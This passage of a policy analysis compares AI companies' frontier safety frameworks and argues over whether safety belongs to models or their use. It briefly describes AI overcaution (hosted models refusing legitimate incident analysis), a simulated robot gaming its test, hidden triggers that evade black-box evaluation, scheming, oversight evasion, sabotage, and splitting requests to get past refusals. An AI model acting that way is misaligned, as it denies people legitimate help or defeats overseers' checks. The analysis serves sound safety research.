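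A better argument is that companies can learn from some failures in time to limit the harm. When a chatbot handles distress badly, staff can find the failures, change the model and test it again, as OpenAI did in October 2025. Some people may be harmed before the fix, but the company can limit the total harm. Nobody can count on a second chance to prevent a pandemic. A rule that delays a release until safeguards are ready therefore makes most sense when the first failure could be a disaster. For harms that build up slowly, usage policies, monitoring and frequent updates may work better.

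Causes are also hard to trace. Someone who dies after months of talking to a chatbot may also have been ill, bereaved or out of work, and the same chatbot may have helped other users through a crisis. Testing the model may not show whether it caused the harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which reports experiments at Google DeepMind, found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. If the same is true of emotional dependence, a company could not infer the harm from the model's replies alone.

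But Akbulut and colleagues also point out that a low level of harm to each person may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is a reason to count diffuse harm. This is partly why they designed their experiments around small harms. Their employer's framework covers manipulation, so at least one company takes the possibility seriously.

The argument from learning depends on how well the company monitors its service. A plane crash makes the news within hours, but 1,000 suicides spread over two years and many countries would go unnoticed in national statistics unless someone looked for a common factor. The difficulty of tracing causes is also less serious than it appears. A doctor can rarely prove that smoking caused one patient's cancer, but researchers established the link by comparing large groups. A company that runs a service can make such comparisons, and it can also change a setting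 for some users but not others.

Google has tried a partial solution to the loss of focus. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. A model that reaches one of these levels gets a risk assessment and safeguards proportionate to the lesser danger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a team member at GovAI, a research organisation, calls this good practice and recommends that other companies consider it, but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. So far, Google has set such levels only for weapons and for a model's ability to escape oversight, although it may add others.

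The arguments for excluding diffuse harm support a separate procedure for it. They give much less support to having no published threshold, because a company can set a limit on slow, scattered harm without using the same experts or the same kind of halt.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the category in the frameworks that comes closest to service-level harm, because it happens in conversation and depends on who is listening. In 2023 OpenAI made it one of four tracked categories, and graded a model by the quality of human persuasion that it could match at almost no cost:

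| Level | Persuasive effect of the model's content |
|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a talk with a typical person |
| High | Comparable to a person who can bring about change across a whole country |
| Critical | Strong enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Even when its framework included persuasion as a category, OpenAI was willing to accept a good deal of everyday persuasion. It expected a model at the Medium level to significantly help ordinary scams and get-out-the-vote campaigns, and it allowed the release of such models. At the High level, it feared dramatic effects on elections.

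In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead handle persuasion through its behaviour specification, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and mentioned its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It also wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without specifying which ones they failed. In the same passage it listed emotional well-being among the subjects it continues to study.

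In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found these reasons unconvincing. He had regarded persuasion as one of the best parts of the 2023 framework. The only technical ground he could find for dropping it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the purpose of that requirement, since people can often deal with a harm after it has begun, and agreed that other teams and society should handle milder forms of persuasion.

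The objection is that a very persuasive model could persuade people not to stop it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince its users, and perhaps its developers, that it was nowhere near that level. Mowshowitz thought this problem would start well below the Critical level.

The objection is strong at the Critical level, because a model that can persuade almost anyone of anything could also persuade them to reject a correction. At lower levels, the objection depends more on evidence than on how the level is defined. Propagandists and advertisers have changed many minds without making correction impossible, and OpenAI can still ban accounts and expose influence campaigns. Mowshowitz was mainly concerned with extreme abilities in future models rather than the harm a companion app might do now. The two concerns overlap, because a user who depends on a companion may resist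 a change that would help them.

Mowshowitz also objected to how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. The 2023 framework had a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", or risks nobody had yet identified. The 2025 criteria require a risk to have a causal pathway and a test before OpenAI tracks it. That standard is hard to meet for a service because staff may learn how people use a feature only after its release.

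### Google adds manipulation, and OpenAI brings it back

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, causing additional expected harm at severe scale. Google told reporters that it had developed tests for this with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

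Google's definition does not require a single incident, so many small effects could in principle add up to harm on a severe scale. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that a threat actor uses the model's abilities to cause harm. For example, a romantic AI companion might make users feel guilty for logging off because its operator profits from longer sessions. The threshold would cover this only if Google regarded the operator as a threat actor and the total harm were severe.

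Google also accepts that manipulation usually works slowly. In the 2026 version, it cites the "lower velocity" of these harms and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to recommend very costly protection for the model's weights. It still includes the category, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI's criteria can exclude a risk altogether if its harms develop slowly.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show what such a test can measure. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then read information cards, while others discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges. The cards and the model both favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative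 tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. Participants then rated their view again and chose whether to commit to an action, first in principle and then with money.

The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country, so a test on British voters may reveal little about financial advice in India. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, and their measure of influence also counts people whom the model convinced with honest arguments. The studies provide good evidence that a company can measure a model's influence on people, but deciding whether that influence would lead to severe harm still requires judgement.

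*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in tests of several frontier models. Rates of manipulation varied widely with the scenario and prompt structure, and testing one kind of behaviour in one setting missed the most important differences. The highest rates appeared only when a prompt explicitly permitted manipulation, which system prompts in real products typically do not do. The researchers did not expect the behaviour to cause substantial near-term harm, but their results suggest that a company should test the prompts and situations of its actual service, since results for the model alone may not carry over.

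In May 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back, as harmful manipulation, in its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It sets out three tiers of capability and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. There it prefers system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, to testing the model beforehand. Anthropic also assesses harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it.

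OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which may become visible only when someone compares many accounts. It is a less convincing reason to skip tests before release, since Google had already published results from its experiments with people when it launched Gemini 3 Pro. A company that relies mainly on monitoring also needs a standard for deciding whether the monitoring works. OpenAI accepts that the best place to control a severe risk may be outside the model, but it does not specify what its monitoring must achieve or what result would delay a release.

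## How the companies' frameworks differ in coverage

OpenAI moved control of one severe risk, manipulation, from the model to the running product when it chose monitoring over pre-release tests. Other companies handle different risks this way, or hardly use this approach at all. The table compares five frameworks from four companies by what the company assesses, what prompts reassessment, whether it uses evidence from real use, whether it covers use by its own staff, and where it deals with the remaining risks.

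| Framework | What the company assesses | What leads to a new assessment | Evidence from real use | Internal use | Where other risks go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier models and AI agents | A release, agent or significant new feature that could reach a threshold existing safeguards don't address | Review if safeguards seem to be failing | Major new agents, and models at or near Critical | Behaviour specification, usage rules, misuse investigations |
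| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Models that meet legal definitions | A material change in capability, use or integration; a serious incident; a six-monthly check | Monitoring and an incident response plan | Only the risk that a model gets around oversight | Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI goes beyond the law |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | Models, with one threshold that depends on use | A report every three to six months; a significantly more capable model | Threat intelligence and bug bounties | Models that pose much greater risks than those already covered | Usage policy and societal impacts research |
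| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | Models, including later versions | New capability that could undermine the earlier conclusion | Incidents in the listed risk areas | High-risk uses | AI Principles and other responsibility practices |
| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 | Models with the tools planned for release | A new model, far more computing power, or tools that add dangerous capability | Major incidents and findings from earlier deployments | Regular assessments | Launch reviews and other safety processes |

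### Testing the model as an attacker would use it

Google's framework focuses most closely on the model itself. It treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version tuned to tutor children and another tuned for romantic companionship could therefore count as one model, although Google promises additional testing of new versions.

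Google tests its models with scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools over many steps, to estimate what people could build with them. It expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so it recommends less costly protection for the weights than it otherwise might.

Meta goes further and evaluates the model "as part of a system", with the scaffolding and tools available in the planned release. If the model will run only on Meta's servers, Meta assumes attackers will use jailbreaks and other clever prompts. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it assumes attackers can also retrain the model. The same model could therefore get a moderate risk rating if Meta hosts it and a high one if Meta publishes the weights.

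Although Meta's framework calls for assessing a system, its tests use the most dangerous system that a competent attacker could make, because Meta wants an upper bound on the risk. Meta may test a version of the model that never refuses, and it gives agents generous computing time. Such a test of a homework tutor would show how much help a criminal could extract, but not how the tutor responds when a thirteen-year-old mentions that she has stopped eating.

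Anthropic includes use in its thresholds, which it lists under the heading "capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. The system must also have a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model might fall below this threshold as a general chatbot but cross it once a company lets it help train its successors.

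Google has a similar threshold. A model reaches Google's first level for accelerating AI research when someone has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster as a result. So a safety framework can set a threshold that depends on how people use a model. Both thresholds, though, concern advanced technical or institutional work, and a companion app has no obvious way to sabotage an AI laboratory, even if millions of teenagers rely on it.

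Anthropic also refers to "product surfaces", the apps and interfaces through which people reach a model. It recommends that developers of models that could help make chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument about two routes to catastrophe, the use of product surfaces and the theft of model weights. The argument must cover the service as people can actually use it, including its jailbreak defences and how quickly the company detects violations. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation but does not guarantee it.

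### A new tool, a new voice or a lower age limit

The differences are easier to see with a single product. Suppose one of these companies ran the romantic companion app from the first section. The company plans to give the companion a tool for running code, add a voice, make the persona more affectionate and lower the minimum age from eighteen to thirteen.

Google requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Staff usually check for such increases after a new round of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data. The code tool might raise concerns if it exposed new abilities, but the new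 persona and age limit would not.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reassesses a model after a deployment change significant enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable. Its examples include adding major new features, releasing the weights, and letting customers train the model further. A smaller model derived from one that stayed below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Of the four changes, only the code tool might plausibly be significant enough to require reassessment.

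The trigger in OpenAI's other framework is broader. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI may have to update its report if the model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk", even when the weights have not changed. The risk must still fall into one of the document's four categories. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, but it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed, so even a hundredfold increase in users would not by itself lead to a new report under this check.

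Meta gives the most detailed list of product changes. It publishes a "preparedness report" when it releases a model trained from scratch, or when a significant update uses substantially more computing power than the last reported version used in total. It also publishes one when changes materially increase a released model's capabilities in the areas the framework covers. Its examples of such changes include tools for running code, automated research, biological analysis, and new kinds of input or output such as speech and robot control.

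For the companion app, this would put the code tool and the voice on Meta's list of changes to consider. The voice would require a report only if it materially increased the model's ability to contribute to a listed catastrophe. A voice for a model that could telephone thousands of fraud victims might meet that test, but a warmer voice for an existing companion probably would not. Meta presumes that smaller modifications carry the same risk rating as the original model, with at least equivalent safeguards. Neither the more affectionate persona nor the lower age limit would need a new report.

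Meta's framework also covers product experiments, such as A/B tests that compare two versions of a product. If a model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the catastrophic risk areas than earlier ones, Meta runs a preliminary assessment before offering it to a limited percentage of users. If the risk turns out to be materially higher, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before it proceeds. This matters because even a 1% test reaches ten million people on a service with a billion users. Google, by contrast, may omit the full assessment for a low-risk release to a small group such as trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

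Anthropic reports on risk largely on a regular schedule. It publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models every three to six months, rather than with each release. In 2024, it tied its comprehensive assessments partly to growth in effective computing power, with a new assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Regular reports can cover gradual changes that would not set off any single trigger.

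Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go about seven months before a regular report covers it. Anthropic reduces this delay by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But putting an unchanged model in a redesigned companion app would not lead to a separate analysis, and the regular report would cover the app only for catastrophic threats.

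None of the five frameworks would require a new assessment just because an operator made an AI companion more affectionate or opened it to thirteen-year-olds. OpenAI's and Meta's broader triggers do cover product design, but only where the design affects a threat already listed in the framework.

### Learning from real use

All four companies recognise that tests before release can miss something. They differ in what they do with the evidence that comes in afterwards.

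Google uses the term post-market monitoring, which is common in product regulation. Information from monitoring may lead staff to update their risk assessments and safeguards or to revise a safety case. A governance body reviews any material revision to a safety case. But Google is referring to incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". That would include a cluster of users who tried to make a nerve agent, but probably not a cluster who stopped sleeping because they could not stop using a chatbot, unless staff suspected harmful manipulation.

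Meta must include evidence from limited tests and internal use in its preparedness reports. It must also update a report after a change that materially alters the earlier assessment, such as a major incident. Meta can add a new risk to the framework based on user feedback and near misses, but the risk must meet four criteria. These closely resemble OpenAI's, without the separate one for measurability. Much of the evidence from a consumer service would not meet them because the harm is too small, or because it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

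OpenAI also has an incident response plan, which is separate from its threshold decisions and broader in scope. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, the plan covers "a range of different types of safety incidents", including those that the law requires OpenAI to report. Staff investigate the cause, contain the harm and then work on longer-term fixes. In principle, this process could pick up a pattern of harm among lonely users, but OpenAI would do a new risk assessment under the framework only if the evidence also undermined its conclusion about systemic risk.

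Of the companies compared, only Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with the description in its latest Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy departures. Each new report must discuss both temporary lapses and permanent changes, and how they affected the overall risk. For instance, if a filter against weapons advice had been switched off for a week, readers should be able to learn about it later. This is useful because a safeguard that worked in testing may be turned off, weakened or applied to only some customers in a live service. The promise in this policy does not cover protections against self-harm or emotional dependence.

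### Use inside the company

The newer frameworks cover internal use at length. A company may let an unreleased model write its code or run experiments for months, with access that no customer has. The Hugging Face break-in described earlier showed why this matters.

OpenAI covers important internal agents if they substantially advance the state of the art. It also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber ability before using that model internally on a large scale. The Frontier Governance Framework is narrower and covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight.

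Google treats misuse differently from other dangers when its models are used internally. It doesn't require the framework's deployment safeguards against misuse for weapons or hacking, because it believes background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by employees. It does require an assessment when a model reaches a threshold for automated research or loss of human control and employees would use it for something risky, such as building the company's security infrastructure.

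Anthropic and Meta both write about the risks of internal use, but for different readers. Anthropic includes an internal model in its public Risk Report if the model could pose misalignment or automated research risks well above those of the models already covered. This covers at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of the model within 30 days of recognising such an increase in risk. Meta assesses internal use regularly, but plans to give its summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate", so the public may learn less about Meta's internal use.

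These provisions are relevant to whether frameworks could cover services, because an internal deployment is a particular use of a model, by known people with particular permissions. Google and Anthropic already assess some such uses separately because access and reliance change the danger. A company could apply the same reasoning to a product for children, since age and dependence also affect the danger. The companies have not done so in these documents, apparently more because of which harms they chose to cover than because of any technical limit of a framework.

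### Meta's exception for large-scale fraud

One category in Meta's framework comes unusually close to covering diffuse harm. Meta's list of catastrophic cyber outcomes includes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". One example is pig butchering, in which a criminal builds a victim's trust over weeks or months, often through a false romance, before persuading them to hand over their savings.

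Meta describes how AI could automate an entire scam operation. A system might choose the victims, write messages as an invented person, manage tens of thousands of realistic accounts and move the money through a chain of banks and digital wallets. Meta's staff and outside experts look for the steps that now limit scammers most, then test whether the AI could remove those limits in a particular type of deployment. The results determine whether the model counts as high risk.

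The losses would fall on many unconnected people, and the deception would usually take time. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that gradual, scattered harm is unsuitable for a framework. Meta can perhaps satisfy its own criterion because stolen money is often impossible to recover, even though the grooming that leads to the theft is slow. OpenAI, by contrast, was willing in 2023 to release models that significantly helped with ordinary scams.

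Meta's fraud category covers criminals who use AI to deceive people, and it requires a large increase in what they can do. A companion app that uses affection to sell subscriptions might rely on some of the same psychology, but its operator would be running a lawful business. The category shows that a company can add up many individual losses when it writes a threshold, but not that Meta intends to do so for harm from its own design choices.

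### Where the remaining risks go

Meta is the most direct about what its criteria leave out. It accepts that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable", calls them serious, and assigns them to other safety and integrity processes. One is a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company. Staff must show that they have sufficiently reduced the risks, and reviewers verify the safeguards before launch. This review sounds much closer to a control on services than the framework itself. But the framework does not set out the standard launches must meet, so a parent or regulator could not use it to check a decision about an AI companion for teenagers.

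Meta brings some wider questions about behaviour into its preparedness reports. It plans to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave, including its honesty and "adherence to standards of reasonable care", then test the model against it and publish the results. These could give outsiders evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, as well as about weapons risks. However, Meta sets no minimum score, so a poor result would not by itself delay a release.

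OpenAI and Anthropic divide the remaining risks among the documents listed in the table. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, separately from either framework. Google says its wider responsibility practices may require stricter safeguards than its framework does.

The division of labour is reasonable, since a company can change a usage policy within days. But neither a usage policy nor a behaviour specification necessarily commits the company to hold back a feature when the remaining risk to users is too high.

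### Companies that start from the use

In its comparison of twelve frameworks, introduced in the first section, METR looks for shared elements such as capability thresholds, protection of weights, deployment safeguards and conditions for stopping, and notes that NVIDIA and Cohere put more stress on risks in particular domains. NVIDIA sells the chips that run most advanced AI and publishes models, while Cohere mainly sells language models to businesses. Both therefore have reason to consider how customers will use a system.

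NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) bases its first risk rating on a model's capabilities, use case and level of autonomy, so the same model could start with different ratings in a homework tutor and a medical device. Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) covers misuse as well as harm from non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. These count as service-level harms here because they depend on what a customer asks the system to do and who is affected. Cohere writes mainly for business customers, so its examples are very different from a teenager's relationship with an AI companion.

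The South Korean internet company NAVER connected release decisions more closely to use. In its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), it planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It also proposed a matrix that classifies systems by whether their purpose is general or special and by how much they need safeguards. Depending on the result, NAVER might release a system and monitor it, limit it to authorised users or hold it back. But NAVER built the matrix around misuse and gave no measure of emotional or developmental harm that would stop a launch.

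Amazon and Microsoft stay closer to the usual pattern. Amazon's 2025 framework covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and calls for re-evaluating a deployed model before a major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities. Microsoft first uses general tests to identify the most capable models, then examines those more closely for dangerous abilities. Its framework would therefore not cover a companion model that is very engaging but does poorly on the general tests.

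xAI is unusual because it set numerical limits on behaviour. In its August 2025 framework, it aimed for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. These limits apply to how the protected model behaves rather than to its full ability, which brings them closer to what users experience. Even so, the framework was about malicious use and loss of control. Grok's Nazi posts of the previous month, which followed a change in its instructions, would not obviously have breached either limit.

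### What the outside scores measure

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It grades those of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

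The scores were low, from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The researchers found that companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, set capability thresholds for pausing development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and Google's version 3.1.

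Some companies have since published more numbers. Meta illustrates its standard for biological risks with a requirement that a model refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers add typical adversarial attacks. Outsiders can discuss these concrete limits, but the limits apply to a safeguard's performance rather than to harm. The percentages don't measure how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill.

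SaferAI's study assesses how well companies manage catastrophic risk, so it doesn't directly grade service-level harm. A company could raise its score by setting a numerical limit on the risk of a biological attack while leaving its age checks unchanged. The criticism about unknown risks is more relevant to services. A company that searched seriously for unlisted risks might find new forms of dependence or manipulation, but it would still have to decide that they were severe enough to include.

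The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses a broader measure in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight developers in six areas, including safety frameworks and current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or slightly lower.

The index therefore does credit companies for addressing some harms that the frameworks exclude. But much of its evidence on current harms comes from benchmarks, in which testers send a model a fixed set of prompts and grade the replies. These tests can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not how many users of a particular service receive it, whether those users are children, or whether the interface keeps them talking for hours. The index also grades developers of large models, so a firm that builds a companion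 app on someone else's model gets no grade. A high grade for the model's developer would be weak evidence that the app is safe.

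## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

The companies' frameworks mostly rest on the assumption that a company can learn how dangerous an AI product is by testing the model inside it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rejected that assumption in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about AI safety by looking at the model alone.

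### The argument from context

Their argument is mainly about misuse. It has two stated premises and one that they leave implicit:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in combination with what else.
2. The model often cannot see those circumstances, and someone with bad intentions can hide them.
3. A protection is only adequate if it can tell harmful uses from harmless ones (the implicit premise).

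If all three claims are true, developers cannot ensure safety through the model alone, and the main defences against misuse must be outside it.

The clearest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, using public information to tailor them to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as ordinary emails from colleagues and marketing departments often do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't shown, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work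 whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and they think the hard part is the practical work, since the basic information is already online. This example holds up less well now than the email example, because GPT-6 Astra's results on laboratory procedures suggest that models can help with some of the practical work too. Many of the questions are still innocent when a student asks them, but answering the wrong person has become more dangerous.

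Narayanan and Kapoor still support some safety work on models. They accept that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used. They also want testers to keep probing models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, which is close to the purpose of a capability threshold.

Some evidence suggests that context matters for ordinary users as well as criminals. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, then had another language model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The rater scored the answers at about 5 (safe) without information about the user, but scored the same answers at about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when given a profile of a highly vulnerable user.

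The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question. This did not fully close the gap, even when professionals had picked the facts most relevant to safety. The size of the drop is uncertain because the team did not check the rater against human experts on a large scale. However, all three models showed a drop for highly vulnerable users in both subjects. Someone who asks how many sleeping tablets are safe may be hiding nothing, but the model may still lack the information to answer well.

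### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is sometimes a model property. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He considered it unhelpful to rule out either level with a blanket statement, because choosing between them takes care in each case.

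This reply is compatible with the premises that harm depends on context and that a model often lacks that context. The disagreement is over the implicit premise that a protection must distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. A crude protection can be worth having if it prevents a lot of harm and places only a small burden on honest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this in a footnote. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They added, however, that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the relevant context in both cases, but refusing all emails would prevent more legitimate use.

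Both sides accept some protections in the model and some outside it, and disagree only about how often the model is the best place for them. That depends on the particular harm, what would be lost if the model refused, and whether a better defence exists elsewhere.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes **downstream safety**, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, from **upstream safety**, which assesses a model's general abilities apart from any specific application. The paper classes the AI companies' safety frameworks as upstream.

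A downstream engineer starts with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. The engineer works back to the faults that could cause it, perhaps a sticking valve, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. The right controls depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

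Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because the engineers had to consider every possible arrangement, such as a motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can assess an AI system's safety properties independently of its surroundings.

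Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its AI was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue its own aims covertly. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. It also gave few details about which employees would use the model and for what.

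Upstream tests are still important in this scheme. Aircraft engineers call failures with consequences far beyond one part "particular risks". An example is an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and colleagues think the dangers that AI frameworks cover are more like these than like ordinary hazards. They suggest that national AI regulators watch for such risks across industries, while existing regulators deal with AI in fields such as shipping. Tests of the model could also give downstream engineers a list of the ways it tends to go wrong.

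The two traditions have very different standards of reliability. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while roughly one in twelve requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests got past Astra's own refusals. McDermid and colleagues made a similar comparison with earlier models and added that nobody can judge whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing the context of use.

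Shared models also create a risk that the operator of a single service may not notice. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every service that uses it unless something downstream catches it. This is a good reason to examine models closely, but Singhal concludes that current frameworks make the model secure without making the system safe, because they enforce limits that developers set for themselves and do not show that society would accept the risk of the whole system. This conclusion understates how much the frameworks already cover services, through measures such as identity checks and bans. Singhal is right, though, that a company could follow its framework fully while a product built on its model remained unsafe.

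### Korzekwa's case against the product safety model

Companies might account for context better by testing AI as they would any other product, in the form that customers will use. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this would not be enough for advanced AI. He criticises a pattern in which a developer builds an AI, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This pattern makes sense for a car, because a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

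Korzekwa first objects that an AI's behaviour in tests does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards. In one experiment, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose a model has an internal switch that turns on when the input has features common in real use but rare in tests, and that the model behaves dangerously only when the switch is on. If each test input had at most a one in 100,000 chance of turning the switch on, testers who tried 10,000 independent inputs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour even once, although it could be common in real use.

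His other objection is that an advanced AI can do harm before anyone releases it, so a review just before launch would come too late. The AI might exploit a weakness in its test environment or manipulate someone involved in its development.

Korzekwa thinks product regulation could be part of a good approach, especially early on, and he does not offer a full alternative. His argument is about powerful AI that might seek influence outside its intended domain. It gives little reason to avoid treating a companion app as a product, since that kind of app does its damage when people use it. The operator can also monitor real conversations, which avoids some of the problem with tests.

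### A harmless request that serves a fraud

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a polite message from a bank asking a customer to confirm an appointment. The request could come from a bank clerk or from a fraudster who plans to add a link to a fake login page. The model cannot distinguish the two from the request alone, so the argument that safety depends on context is strong in this case.

The argument needs some updating for agents. The model in the 2024 example only writes an email, and the criminal does the rest. An agent that writes the email, builds the false page and collects the passwords has the whole fraud in its context, and its developer can train it to refuse.

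A careful criminal can get around this by splitting the job into requests that each look innocent. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes this tactic for dangerous biology questions. One of its criteria for protections is that the real-world information they use should be hard for an adversary to manipulate. Account histories and identity checks are harder to fake than a user's own explanation, but they are part of the service rather than the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also think misuse is much easier to identify by looking back over an account, because investigators can consider hundreds of requests together and may have evidence of an actual attack.

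Missing context can also lead a model to refuse people it should help. Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial* reports that when Hugging Face used AI to analyse an attack on its own systems, some hosted models blocked the work because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face ran another model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines for part of its response to the attack.

Testing the model is still useful for estimating how much of a fraud it could automate, as Meta does for large-scale scams. Banks and email providers can use the result to predict how many attacks to expect, but not to identify which polite message is part of a fraud.

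### A model whose weights are public

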